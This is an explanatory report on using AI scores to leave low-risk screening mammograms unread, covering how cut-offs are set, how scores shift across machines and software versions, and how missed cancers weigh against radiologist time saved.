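# AI rule-out triage in mammography screening: leaving AI-negative mammograms unread

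## How screening mammograms are read and where AI can enter

Breast cancer screening offers women without symptoms regular breast X-rays, called mammograms, to find cancers early, when treatment is more successful. Doctors called radiologists read the mammograms, nearly all of which are normal. Artificial intelligence (AI) software can now give each examination a score that rises with the suspicion of cancer. One way to use this score is rule-out triage, in which a clinic reports every examination at or below a chosen score, the cut-off, as normal without a radiologist reading it. These are called ruled-out examinations. Those that score above the cut-off are called retained examinations, and radiologists still read them.

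How much is lost by leaving a mammogram unread depends on how well human readers perform today, which differs between countries that use one reader per mammogram and countries that use two.

### The examination and who has it

A standard examination consists of four X-ray images, one of each breast from above and one of each at an angle. Digital mammography produces flat images, in which dense but healthy tissue can overlap a tumour and hide it. Tomosynthesis, also known as 3D mammography or DBT, produces a stack of thin image slices, which reduces the overlap but takes a radiologist longer to read. American clinics took up tomosynthesis quickly after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 2011, and by 2022 it was the most common screening method there, according to Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee (2023), in *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*.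 Norway's national programme, BreastScreen Norway, uses digital mammography for screening.

Screening ages and intervals vary. The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force's *Final Recommendation Statement* (2024) recommends a mammogram every other year from age 40 to 74. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* strongly recommend screening for women aged 50 to 69, preferably every two years, and make weaker recommendations for women aged 45 to 49 and 70 to 74. Norway invites women aged 50 to 69 every two years, and Britain invites women aged 50 to 70 every three. The interval determines how long a woman with an overlooked cancer may wait for her next screening examination.

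Few women who attend screening have cancer. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) examined 114,229 screening mammograms from one Californian centre, of which 864 (0.76 per cent) were followed by a cancer diagnosis within a year.

### One reader

In the United States, one radiologist usually interprets each examination, which is called single reading. The figures that follow are for 10,000 women who have tomosynthesis there, rounded to whole women. The rates come from the 458,175 tomosynthesis examinations, carried out between 2011 and 2018, that Onega and colleagues linked to cancer registries.

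The radiologist compares the images with any earlier ones and gives the examination a category on a standard reporting scale. Of 10,000 women screened, 9,166 get a normal result and come back when their next examination is due. The radiologist recalls the other 834 for further tests, usually extra X-ray views or an ultrasound scan. Most of them turn out to have nothing wrong. For about 165, the radiologist recommends a biopsy, in which a doctor takes a small tissue sample for the laboratory. About 142 women have a recorded biopsy, and 50 of them have cancer. Other recalled women are diagnosed by a slower route, which brings the total diagnosed within 12 months of the recall to 58.

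All the basic measures of screening come out of this one group:

- The **recall rate** is the share of screened women whom radiologists call back, here 834 in 10,000, or 8.3 per cent.
- The 58 cancers are **screen-detected cancers**, diagnosed after recall from a screening examination, and they give a **cancer detection rate** of 5.8 per 1,000 women.
- Eight of the 9,166 women with a normal result learn within the year that they have cancer after all. These are **interval cancers**, diagnosed after a negative examination and before the next one is due, often because the woman has noticed a symptom.
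- **Sensitivity** is the share of women with cancer whom the radiologist recalled: 58 out of 66, or about 88 per cent (87.4 per cent before rounding to whole women).
- **Specificity** is the share of women without cancer who got a normal result: 9,158 out of 9,934, or 92.2 per cent. The other 776 are false positives, women who went through a recall for nothing.

Sensitivity is the hardest of these to measure because nobody knows how many cancers were present on the day of screening. Researchers can only count the ones that are eventually found, so measured sensitivity falls the longer they wait. In the British study *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) followed 45,602 women for 39 months and counted as missed both the interval cancers and the cancers found at the next screening round. On that count, ordinary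 human reading had a sensitivity of 48.0 per cent, though many of the extra cancers may have been invisible or absent at the first examination. Any claim that software catches a certain percentage of cancers therefore needs to specify which cancers were counted and over how many months.

### Two readers

Most European programmes use double reading. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) describes the process in Norway, where two breast radiologists independently score each breast from 1 (negative) to 5 (high suspicion of malignancy). If both radiologists score both breasts 1, the woman gets a normal result. If either gives a score of 2 or more, the examination goes to a consensus meeting, where two or sometimes three radiologists decide whether to recall her.

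If the same 10,000 women were screened in the Norwegian programme at its 2024 rates, 720 examinations would go to consensus, 320 women would be called back for tests and 63 would have a screen-detected cancer. Interval cancers take two years to count, so their rate comes from an earlier period. *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms* reports 1.8 interval cancers and 6.2 screen-detected cancers per 1,000 examinations for 2017 to 2021. For 10,000 women, that is 18 interval cancers and 62 screen-detected cancers, a sensitivity of about 78 per cent. This is not directly comparable with the American figure of 88 per cent, which counts interval cancers over one year instead of two.

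The second reader does not account for all of the gap in recalls, 320 women against 834, because the women's ages, the imaging methods and the expectations under which radiologists train also differ. The effect of consensus is clearer within a single programme. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* covers 401,682 women in England whose mammograms went to two readers. Among women who had been screened before, the first reader wanted to recall 390 in every 10,000 and the second 361. After arbitration, in which further readers settle a disagreement, 301 were recalled. So a second reader adds a chance of spotting something, and the discussion afterwards removes many false alarms. The European Commission suggests double reading over single reading on similar grounds, as a conditional recommendation with moderate certainty.

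Arbitration differs between programmes, which affects how much work AI saves. Of the two London centres that Warren and colleagues studied, one arbitrated only the cases where readers disagreed and the other arbitrated every proposed recall.

### Five places for the software

AI can enter this process at several points, which differ most in how many people still read an examination that the AI has given a low score.

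| Role of the software | People who look at a low-scoring examination, single reading | People who look at a low-scoring examination, double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering the worklist | 1 | 2 |
| Marking findings for the radiologist | 1 | 2 |
| Replacing the second reader | does not apply | 1 |
| Sending low-scoring examinations to one reader instead of two | does not apply | 1 |
| Rule-out triage | 0 | 0 |

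Ordering the worklist lets radiologists reach the most suspicious examinations first, but they still read every examination. Marking findings, or decision support, has a longer history. In the early 2000s, clinics tried an older generation of such software, called computer-aided detection. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it marked far too many harmless spots, and that in a large study of community practice it failed to improve accuracy and worsened some measures. Current software learns image features directly from large sets of labelled mammograms. Hovda and colleagues consider it still unclear whether showing its marks to a radiologist makes reading faster or slower.

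When software replaces the second reader, one human still reads every mammogram. Warren and colleagues simulated this on past examinations and had 22 readers carry out the arbitration afresh. Sensitivity and specificity were non-inferior to those of two human readers, meaning not worse by more than a margin fixed beforehand at five percentage points. The number of readings fell by half. Because the software and the human often disagreed, arbitrations rose by 22 per cent at the centre that arbitrated every recall and by 142 per cent at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements. Total reading time fell by 40 per cent, assuming that one arbitration takes five times as long as one reading.

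If one reader handles the low-scoring examinations, a second is needed only for the suspicious ones. A new Italian guideline proposes that not every screening mammogram needs two radiologists, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Oncological prevention*. The European Commission is more cautious. It suggests double reading with AI support and advises against replacing double reading with a single AI-supported reader, though it rates the evidence for both recommendations as very low certainty.

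Rule-out triage is the only role in the table that leaves some mammograms with no human reader. A double-reading programme loses two human readings of each ruled-out examination, while a single-reading clinic loses one. Authors use "triage" both for cutting two readers to one and for cutting them to none, but evidence for the first is not evidence for the second.

### Why anyone would leave a mammogram unread

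The main argument for using AI is that there are too few radiologists for the work. Britain has 30 per cent fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, and Warren and colleagues cite a forecast that the shortfall will reach 40 per cent by 2028. Hovda and colleagues report a shortage of breast radiologists in Norway and in Europe generally. The United States has about 40 million mammograms to read each year. In *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices*, Fan, Thompson and colleagues (2023), most of them FDA scientists, cite reported shortages there and advice that women start screening earlier.

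Of the 10,000 American women above, 9,934 had no cancer, so radiologists spent almost all their reading time on examinations with nothing to find. Double reading roughly doubles the human work on these overwhelmingly negative examinations, as Chae (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*. If software could reliably identify a large share of the normal examinations, radiologists could give more attention to the rest.

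Replacing one of the two readers with AI would free little radiologist time in Norway. Reading screening mammograms took up 9 per cent of radiologists' total working time at the Norwegian breast centres, so halving it would free 4.5 per cent. The median reading took 25 seconds, but Hovda and colleagues deliberately allowed one minute per reading, five minutes of two or three radiologists' time per consensus case, and an hour of one radiologist's time per recalled woman. For 10,000 women, this comes to roughly 333 hours of reading, 150 hours of consensus and 320 hours of recall assessment. Replacing one reader would save about 167 hours, but a rise in the recall rate from 3.2 to 4.9 per cent would add 167 recalls and use up all of that time.

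Rule-out triage could do better than this because it can remove both readings of an examination and spare some healthy women a recall. It could hardly fix a shortage that affects all of radiology. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomed a large trial of AI-assisted screening but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. The argument that triage saves labour is probably stronger in the United States than in Norway because tomosynthesis takes longer to read, but a Norwegian time study can't settle that.

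The drawback is that some of the ruled-out examinations will contain a cancer that a radiologist would have seen. The woman gets a normal result and, unless a symptom appears, has no reason to see a doctor until her next screening, one to three years later. Fan and colleagues point out that the same software that spares a healthy woman a false alarm can discard the images of a woman who is ill. Choosing a cut-off therefore means weighing the caseload reduction (the share of examinations that radiologists no longer read) against the false omission rate (the share of ruled-out examinations in which cancer is present).

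An often-cited estimate, pooled from nine studies by Ciurescu and colleagues, puts the sensitivity of AI reading alone at 73.3 per cent, which would leave about 18 of the 66 cancers in our American group without a flag. But those studies mostly used the software to do a reader's job, flagging the small minority of women who might need a recall. A rule-out cut-off can be set much lower, so that fewer cancers fall below it. How many fewer has to be measured, and the result may not carry over from one clinic to another, since accuracy varied widely between the studies.

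Women's concerns about AI in breast screening go beyond missed cancers. For *How should artificial intelligence be used in breast screening?* (2025), Popic, Marinovich and colleagues held eight discussion groups with 40 Australian women in 2022. They explained the evidence available at the time and asked the women to judge four ways of using AI. The women rejected AI working alone, citing the loss of human control, accountability, and radiologists' jobs and skills. They were divided on leaving only low-risk mammograms to AI. Some liked the idea of directing radiologists to the difficult cases. Others believed human control meant that a person decides on every mammogram, and better accuracy figures did not change their minds. A few suggested that radiologists should check a sample of the mammograms left to AI.

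The shortage argument did not persuade everyone either. Some women suspected the real motive was to cut costs, and others asked why the health service was not training more radiologists. The study cannot show how common these views are, because its 40 participants were volunteers and were more often university-educated than Australian women of their age.

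## How the software scores a mammogram and the cut-off is set

In rule-out triage, the software computes a score from the images of each mammogram, and radiologists don't read mammograms that score below a cut-off. People choose the cut-off in advance, usually from the scores of past examinations. If those examinations came from a different population of women or another mammography machine, or were scored by an earlier version of the software, the cut-off can be wrong even if the software ranks mammograms well.

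### From four images to one score

The software starts with the four standard images. Some products first even out differences in brightness between manufacturers' machines. ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara does this and then runs two kinds of neural network, as *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* describes for an earlier version. One detects calcifications, tiny calcium deposits that sometimes accompany early cancer, and the other detects soft-tissue lesions. Transpara merges their findings into suspicious regions and scores each from 1 to 100. The most suspicious region across the four images determines the examination's score, from 1 to 10.

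Other products also score the whole examination by its most suspicious finding. Lunit's software scores each of the four images from 0 to 100 and takes the highest, according to *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*. Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, write the rule as max(p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄), where p₁ to p₄ are the image scores. If the four images score 4, 6, 3 and 41, the examination scores 41, and with a cut-off of 20 a radiologist reads it. Averaging the image scores would give 13.5, and the examination would go unread.

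Averaging the scores would be a poor choice because cancer usually affects only one breast. In the Canadian screening data that Shafie and colleagues used, only 337 of the 652 images from the 149 examinations with cancer showed an affected breast. The drawback of taking the maximum is that one misleading spot in an otherwise clear set of images is enough to keep the examination on the radiologist's list.

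A score is useful for ranking examinations from least to most suspicious, but a score of 30 out of 100 does not mean a 30 per cent chance of cancer. Shafie and colleagues warn against reading their model's scores as probabilities because they trained it on batches with a far higher proportion of cancers than a screening clinic sees. Where to set the cut-off in the ranking is a separate decision.

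### Fixing the cut-off by share or by target

One method fixes the share of examinations to leave unread. Transpara's ten categories suit this method because its maker calibrated them to hold about 10 per cent of examinations each (Larsen, Aglen and colleagues, 2022, *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*). Cut-offs of 5, 7 and 9 should therefore leave about 50, 70 and 90 per cent of examinations unread, respectively. A clinic can set such a cut-off without knowing who turned out to have cancer, and it knows roughly how much reading it will save.

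The other method sets the cut-off to meet a target, such as a minimum sensitivity. The clinic or the manufacturer collects past examinations with known outcomes, ranks the cancers by score and raises the cut-off until the permitted fraction of cancers falls below it. Shafie and colleagues, who also build a statistical bound on missed cancers into their method, used targets of 98 and 95 per cent. With 149 cancers, a target of 98 per cent lets at most two fall below the cut-off, so the third-lowest-scoring cancer effectively sets it, and a few unusual cases can move it a long way.

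The cut-off can be set to meet a target other than sensitivity. The *Reader bias* study used a cut-off of 40 on Lunit's scale, which earlier work had chosen to match the specificity of the average screening radiologist. A cut-off chosen this way suits software that flags women for recall better than it suits rule-out triage.

Setting the cut-off by share of examinations fixes the workload and lets the number of missed cancers vary, while setting it by a sensitivity target does the reverse. Neither quantity stays fixed when the software is used in a different population. A clinic that chooses "the lowest 50 per cent" installs the median score from the reference population. If local women tend to score higher, perhaps because more of them have dense breasts, fewer than half will fall below that score. In *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, a quarter of the 2,652 examinations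 contained cancer, and a cut-off of 2 removed 17 per cent of the reading instead of the 20 per cent expected from the scale. The extra cancers, which tend to score high, probably explain at least part of the difference.

Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, measured the same effect on cut-offs set by target. Using examinations from three Swedish regions, they set the cut-off for each of three AI systems to match the cancer detection rate of two radiologists, then repeated this with deliberately skewed samples. Setting the cut-off only on women aged 40 to 49 and applying it to everyone raised false positives by 130 to 232 per cent, depending on the system. All three systems performed worse in younger women, so they needed a more lenient cut-off to match the radiologists. A cut-off set on women aged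 70 to 74 lowered cancer detection by 2 to 9 per cent.

### Adding a measure of uncertainty

Both methods assume that a low score is reliable. Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands and her colleagues doubted this because neural networks tend to be overconfident, so they had their model estimate its own uncertainty alongside the score. Their study, described in the Radiological Society of North America release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), covered 41,469 examinations of 15,522 women in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018, with 332 screen-detected and 34 interval cancers.

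The team tried eight ways of measuring uncertainty. The best was the entropy of the model's probability for the most suspicious region. This entropy is highest when the probability is near one half and falls towards zero as the probability approaches 0 or 1. Two radiologists read any examination with high uncertainty, whatever its score. If the uncertainty was low, the score alone determined whether the woman got a normal result or a recall. The team tuned the uncertainty and score thresholds on half of the data and tested them on the other half.

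In the test half, the model classified 38.1 per cent of examinations without a radiologist, and radiologists read the rest. The simulated cancer detection rate was 6.6 per 1,000, against 6.7 for double reading, and the recall rate was about 24 per 1,000 for both. The uncertainty estimate separated easy from hard cases. The area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen examination with cancer scores higher than one without, was 0.96 where the model was certain and 0.87 where it was not. The strategy would have missed only one screen-detected cancer on which the model was certain, a ductal carcinoma in situ (a cancer still confined to the milk ducts) in a woman of 52 whose breast one of the two radiologists had also scored as normal.

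Most of the 38 per cent of mammograms that the model read alone were, in effect, rule-out triage. The model alone accounted for 19 per cent of recalls, or about 4.5 women in every 1,000 screened, so about 376 in every 1,000 would have received a normal result that no radiologist had checked. Verboom and her colleagues also propose a version limited to rule-out, in which the software reads alone only when the score is low and the certainty high, according to AJMC's *AI Assisted Mammography Practical Applications*.

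*AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*, a summary of the study, reports that when the team ignored uncertainty and dismissed only the lowest-scoring examinations, radiologists still had to read 91.1 per cent of all examinations to keep detection and recall at the level of double reading. This reduced reading by about 9 per cent, compared with 38 per cent when the team used uncertainty. It is unclear how well the result generalises, because the model was not a commercial product and the requirement to match double reading was strict. Every examination also came from one screening unit and one manufacturer's machines, so the study cannot show whether either threshold would hold elsewhere.

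### The same cut-off on different machines

Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, tested a single cut-off on three makes of machine within one programme. They ran ProFound AI, a commercial product that scores examinations from 0 to 100, on 22,673 mammograms taken in 2022 and 2023 at six sites in the Swiss canton of St. Gallen. The women were aged 50 to 69, and two radiologists had read every examination as usual. Screening detected 115 cancers, and another 15 interval cancers were diagnosed within a year.

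The researchers looked for the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, a criterion known as the Youden index. They found a cut-off of 23 for all machines together, then repeated the search for each machine separately.

| | Siemens Inspiration | Philips L50 | GE Pristina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 11,773 | 5,764 | 5,136 |
| Median score, all examinations | 10 | 3 | 8 |
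| Median score, screen-detected cancers | 75 | 28 | 74 |
| Examinations below the common cut-off of 23 | 76.5% | 95.0% | 77.3% |
| Screen-detected cancers below it | 2 of 62 | 12 of 33 | 2 of 20 |
| The machine's own cut-off | 37 | 16 | 30 |
| Examinations below its own cut-off | 87.1% | 91.6% | 82.8% |
| Screen-detected cancers below it | 4 of 62 | 8 of 33 | 2 of 20 |

With the same cut-off for all machines, more than a third of the cancers that radiologists had found on Philips images scored below it. Differences between the women do not explain this, because after adjustment for age, breast density, family history, earlier surgery and whether it was a first screening, the mean score was still 6.4 on the Philips machine, against 16.6 on the Siemens and 15.8 on the GE. Separate cut-offs for each machine helped, but 8 of the 33 Philips cancers still scored too low. Changing the cut-off corrects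 for a shift in the scores, but not for scores that separate cancers from normal breasts less well.

These cut-offs are much higher than a cautious programme would use to leave mammograms unread, since the Youden index gives no special weight to a missed cancer. Scores also differ between machines at the bottom of the scale. On the Philips machine, 53 per cent of examinations scored 3 or less, compared with at most a quarter on either of the others. A programme that ruled out everything up to 3 would unintentionally leave more than twice as large a share of mammograms unread at the Philips sites as at the others.

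The manufacturer had licensed the software for all three machines, and neither the programme nor its radiologists knew beforehand that the scores differed. Blum and colleagues suspect that the scores differed because of a lack of training images, since a company executive told them that the training set came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Their evidence is limited because the numbers of cancers are small and they chose and tested the cut-offs on the same examinations, which tends to make the separate cut-offs look better than they are.

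The Swedish simulations point to the same weakness, but with the shift in the opposite direction. When Schurz and colleagues set a cut-off on Philips images and applied it to GE images, cancer detection fell by 13 to 33 per cent, which means the GE images scored lower. The AI systems were different, and the machine models may have been too. A programme therefore can't use a standard correction for Philips or GE, because the shift depends on the combination of machine and software.

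Some studies did not find this problem. In *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system*, normal examinations were spread evenly over the ten categories on both Siemens and Hologic machines, though Blum and colleagues note that the software had been trained on images from both. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* found AI non-inferior as a second reader on each manufacturer's machines, but there the human reader could catch what the software had scored too low.

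### Updates and missed recalibration

A cut-off can become unsuitable after a software update to either the X-ray machine or the AI product. Ciurescu and colleagues describe a British regional programme in which the AI would have recalled 48.3 per cent of women at the manufacturer's preset cut-off. A locally calibrated cut-off lowered the rate, but recalls under it roughly tripled after an upgrade to the mammography machines' software. The overall rate came down to 13.0 per cent only with a separate cut-off for each software version.

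In rule-out triage, a rise in scores like this would cancel most of the workload saving, but radiologists would soon notice that they were reading far more examinations than planned. A fall in scores is more dangerous. More examinations would drop below the cut-off and go unread, and the shorter worklist would look like success until the interval cancers appeared a year or more later.

Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, isolated the effect of an AI update by running versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations, all from Siemens machines. The new version ranked cancers better. With a cut-off of 7, both versions would have left about 68 per cent of examinations unread, but the number of screen-detected cancers among them fell from 32 with version 1.7 to 10 with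 version 2.1, while interval cancers rose from 61 to 67.

The update shrank category 1 from 12.2 to 9.0 per cent of examinations, so a programme that ruled out only that category would have lost about a quarter of its caseload reduction. Eleven screen-detected cancers also dropped out of the highest category, including three that both radiologists had rated at least moderately suspicious, which shows that an update can be worse for some women even if it is better on average.

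Old data can mislead in the same way as old software. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues ran Google's mammography software in the background at 12 London sites, where it had no influence on care (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026). They had set the cut-offs using examinations that were mostly eight years old. In the first two weeks or so, the AI would have recalled 11.3 per cent of women at one screening service and 12.3 per cent at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8 and 5.3 per cent. The AUC was 0.98, the same as on the old data, so the software still ranked the examinations as well as before, but the cut-offs were wrong for the new ones.

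The team then moved the cut-offs, and the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7 and 10.0 per cent. The second rate was still more than five percentage points above the human reader's, although the team had aimed for a gap of at most two. A newer mammography machine was probably part of the cause, since in the team's older data the same software had recalled 10.9 per cent of women on a newer Hologic model and 6.3 per cent on its predecessor.

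Programmes do not always manage to recalibrate. The manufacturer recommended recalibration before the GEMINI study in Scotland, but de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* that time and governance constraints ruled it out. They used cut-offs from earlier data at the same site and paused all changes to the mammography machines for the seven months of the study. A permanent service could not keep up such a pause, because it eventually has to replace its machines.

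### Before a programme switches on a cut-off

The obvious precaution is to validate the software locally by running it silently on the programme's own recent examinations, separately for each machine, before leaving any unread. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points in any one group of women takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers. Screening on the Philips machine in St. Gallen detected 33 in two years. If the same number is needed for each machine, and there is no clear reason why it shouldn't be, that site would need about nine years to collect even 150 cancers and validate its own cut-off, and it would probably have replaced the machine by then.

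Programmes can shorten this by using their archives or by pooling data with others that use the same machine and software versions. They also don't need to process every normal mammogram. Schurz and colleagues compared a full year of about 40,900 examinations with a sample of 5,201 that kept all 867 cancers and five normal examinations for each. After they reweighted the sample to the true proportions, it gave nearly the same estimates as the full year.

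They also conclude that any change of screening equipment calls for recalibration. An update of the AI product should too, given the Norwegian results. Between such changes, a programme can monitor the share of examinations in each score band on each machine. This requires no data on cancer outcomes and would have revealed the Swiss discrepancy within weeks. Detecting a loss of accuracy that leaves those shares unchanged requires following the women up or auditing a sample of the unread mammograms.

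Finally, some examinations never get a valid score, and a programme has to send these to a radiologist by treating a missing score as a high one. Google's software did not accept images of women with breast implants, sets with missing or additional views, or images below a certain size. In GEMINI, the product's exclusion criteria ruled out 10.4 per cent of the examinations it received. In St. Gallen, one site's machine was incompatible with the AI until September 2023, which took 4,256 of an initial 28,016 examinations out of the study, and another 485 failed for technical reasons or because images were incomplete. Blum and colleagues would also stop using the software on any machine where it performs badly even with a cut-off set for that machine.

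## Weighing the reading saved against the cancers missed

Even a cut-off tuned to the right machine and software version leaves some mammograms with cancer unread. Researchers have proposed several ways to weigh these missed cancers against the reading saved, and the same cut-off can look harmless by one measure and alarming by another.

### Why 99 per cent right means little

The simplest measure is the negative predictive value, the share of ruled-out examinations that turn out to be free of cancer, which equals 100 per cent minus the false omission rate. It is always high in screening because most mammograms are free of cancer. Of the Californian mammograms that Bernstein and colleagues scored, 99.24 per cent were. A clinic that ruled out half of those mammograms by tossing a coin would have a negative predictive value of about 99.24 per cent, but it would leave about half of the cancers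 unread.

Bernstein and colleagues used Mirai, an open-source model that estimates the risk of breast cancer within a year on a scale from 0 to 1. The negative predictive value was 99.88 per cent at a cut-off of 0.05 and 99.74 per cent at 0.20. At an unrealistic cut-off of 0.85, it would still have been 99.30 per cent, even though radiologists would have read only 137 of the 114,229 examinations, leaving 804 of the 864 cancers unread.

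It is more useful to compare a ruled-out woman's chance of having cancer with the average for all women screened, which was 0.76 per cent. Women ruled out at random would have the same average chance. At a cut-off of 0.20, a ruled-out woman's chance was 0.26 per cent, about a third of the average. At a cut-off of 0.05, it was 0.12 per cent, about a sixth.

The negative predictive value also depends on how common cancer is in the sample. At 0.20, Mirai retained 74 per cent of the cancers and ruled out 75 per cent of the cancer-free examinations. If 15 per cent of the women in a sample had cancer, the same performance would give a negative predictive value of only 94.3 per cent. *Improving Workflow Efficiency for Mammography Using Machine Learning*, an early study by Kyono, Gilbert and van der Schaar, used mammograms of more than 7,000 women whom British centres had recalled for assessment.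 Cancer is far more common among recalled women than among all women screened, so a predictive value from one group does not apply to the other.

Formal guarantees of overall accuracy have the same weakness. In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied software that either released lung cancer patients without review or passed them to a doctor. They set its cut-offs with conformal prediction, a statistical method that keeps the overall error rate below a chosen limit. They show that if the limit is α and a share π of patients have the outcome the model is predicting, the method protects at least 1 − α/π of those patients. In their study π was about 23 per cent, so a limit of 10 per cent guaranteed protection for only 56 per cent of the patients with the outcome. In breast screening, where π is 0.76 per cent,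 software could miss every cancer and still meet a guarantee of 99 per cent overall accuracy.

### Counting the cancers that triage would lose

Bernstein and colleagues replace the negative predictive value with three versions of the false omission rate, which differ in the cancers they count. At a cut-off of 0.20, Mirai would have ruled out 85,220 examinations, or 75 per cent of the caseload. Of these, 223 contained cancer, a gross false omission rate of 0.26 per cent.

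The gross rate overstates the harm, because radiologists had missed 82 of those 223 cancers in ordinary reading and triage would not have changed the outcome for these women. Radiologists had recalled the other 141 women, who would have received a normal result under triage. Counting only these 141 gives the net false omission rate of 0.17 per cent.

Triage might also help radiologists find cancers they used to miss, because they would have fewer examinations to read, would see cancer more often, and would know that the software had selected each examination. Radiologists had missed 66 cancers among the retained examinations. If they found 30 per cent of these, about 20, the loss would fall from 141 cancers to 121, which gives an adjusted net false omission rate of 0.14 per cent.

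At a cut-off of 0.05, Mirai would have ruled out 41,127 examinations, or 36 per cent. These contained 49 cancers, including 30 that radiologists had recalled and that would be missed if the examinations went unread. Radiologists had missed 129 cancers in the remaining examinations, and Bernstein and colleagues assume that radiologists would now find 30 per cent of them, or about 39. Because this assumed gain is larger than the loss, the study estimates that ruling out 36 per cent of examinations would lead to no additional missed cancers.

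The table adds two other cut-offs from their data. The break-even column gives the share of previously missed cancers that radiologists would have to find for triage not to reduce the total number of cancers detected.

| Cut-off | Caseload reduction | Cancers ruled out | Of these, recalled by radiologists | Retained cancers that radiologists had missed | Gain needed to break even | False recalls avoided |
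|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 9.9% | 3 | 2 | 147 | 1% | 593 |
| 0.05 | 36.0% | 49 | 30 | 129 | 23% | 2,444 |
| 0.10 | 56.0% | 123 | 75 | 100 | 75% | 4,109 |
| 0.20 | 74.6% | 223 | 141 | 66 | impossible | 5,803 |

The rates can be misleading because each is divided by the number of ruled-out examinations, which grows with the cut-off. As the cut-off rises from 0.05 to 0.20, the net false omission rate a little more than doubles, from 0.07 to 0.17 per cent, while the number of women whose detected cancer would be missed rises nearly fivefold, from 30 to 141.

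### If radiologists find nothing extra

Bernstein and colleagues say that the 30 per cent gain is an illustration and that the true figure is unknown. They also ran the calculation with 10, 50 and 70 per cent. Their net rate amounts to assuming a gain of zero, though they did not feature that case.

With no gain, radiologists would have found 686 of the 864 cancers at a cut-off of 0.05 instead of 716, and sensitivity would have fallen from 83 to 79 per cent. At 0.20 they would have found 575, or 67 per cent. Even at 0.02, where the software removes only a tenth of the reading, two women whose cancers were detected would have had them missed. The headline result of a 36 per cent reduction in reading with no fewer cancers found therefore depends on a gain of at least 23 per cent.

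At a cut-off of 0.20, no improvement in how well radiologists read the remaining mammograms could prevent a drop in the number of cancers found. The software passed on only 641 of the 864 cancers (74 per cent), while radiologists reading every mammogram found 83 per cent. A loss is certain once the software passes on fewer cancers than radiologists currently find. In these data that happens between cut-offs of 0.11 and 0.12, at a caseload reduction of about 60 per cent.

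Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that the gain probably isn't the same at every cut-off either. Ruling out a tenth of the examinations barely changes what a radiologist sees, while ruling out three-quarters raises the share of remaining examinations with cancer from 0.76 to 2.2 per cent. They suggest measuring the gain in a study where radiologists read the same mammograms without AI and then after triage at several cut-offs. A regulator could then allow the cut-off at which the adjusted rate is zero. The proposal is sensible, but the scheme's safety would depend on how radiologists read in a test, which may differ from how they read on an ordinary working day.

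The Californian data also have limits. Bernstein and colleagues left out women without a full year of follow-up at the centre. They did not count cancers diagnosed after that year, so the figures for cancers in ruled-out examinations are probably somewhat low. Some radiologists also had tomosynthesis images, which Mirai cannot use.

### What each saved reading costs

Raising the cut-off misses progressively more cancers for each reading saved. A cut-off of 0.02 saves 11,287 readings and misses two of the detected cancers, or one for every 5,600 readings saved. Raising it to 0.05 saves another 29,840 readings and misses another 28 cancers, or one for every 1,070. The rate is one cancer for every 510 readings from 0.05 to 0.10, and one for every 320 from 0.10 to 0.20. At one minute per reading, the time allowed in the Norwegian time study, the last step saves about five hours of a radiologist's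 time for each cancer missed. Tomosynthesis takes longer to read, but probably not long enough to make that step worthwhile.

Bernstein and colleagues nevertheless describe 0.20 as "mathematically optimal" because it maximises the Youden index, which gives one per cent of the women with cancer the same weight as one per cent of the women without it. The data contain 131 cancer-free examinations for every cancer, so in effect one cancer counts as much as 131 normal examinations. That could be defensible if those 131 women all faced an unnecessary recall. In rule-out triage, however, retaining a normal examination usually means only that someone has to read it, and 131 readings take about two hours.

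Changing the criterion used to choose a cut-off can move it a long way. Pamova, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds*, compared the Youden index with their own formula on the mammograms of 663,606 women in Moscow. Switching from the Youden index to their formula raised the highest sensitivity among three AI products from 72 to 99 per cent and reduced the lowest specificity from 75 to 48 per cent. Their formula departs from the standard calculation of net benefit. They also judged the software against radiologists' reports instead of confirmed cancers, so the study can't show how many cancers either cut-off would have missed.

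### Cancers and false recalls on one scale

Triage also spares some healthy women a recall. Radiologists falsely recalled 9,176 women in Bernstein and colleagues' data, and triage at a cut-off of 0.05 would have spared 2,444 of them. Bernstein and colleagues largely set this benefit aside. They argue that false positives are unlikely to vary much with the cut-off, because 98 to 99 per cent of retained examinations are cancer-free at any cut-off they considered. But not every retained examination leads to a recall, so that percentage does not show how many women would be falsely recalled.

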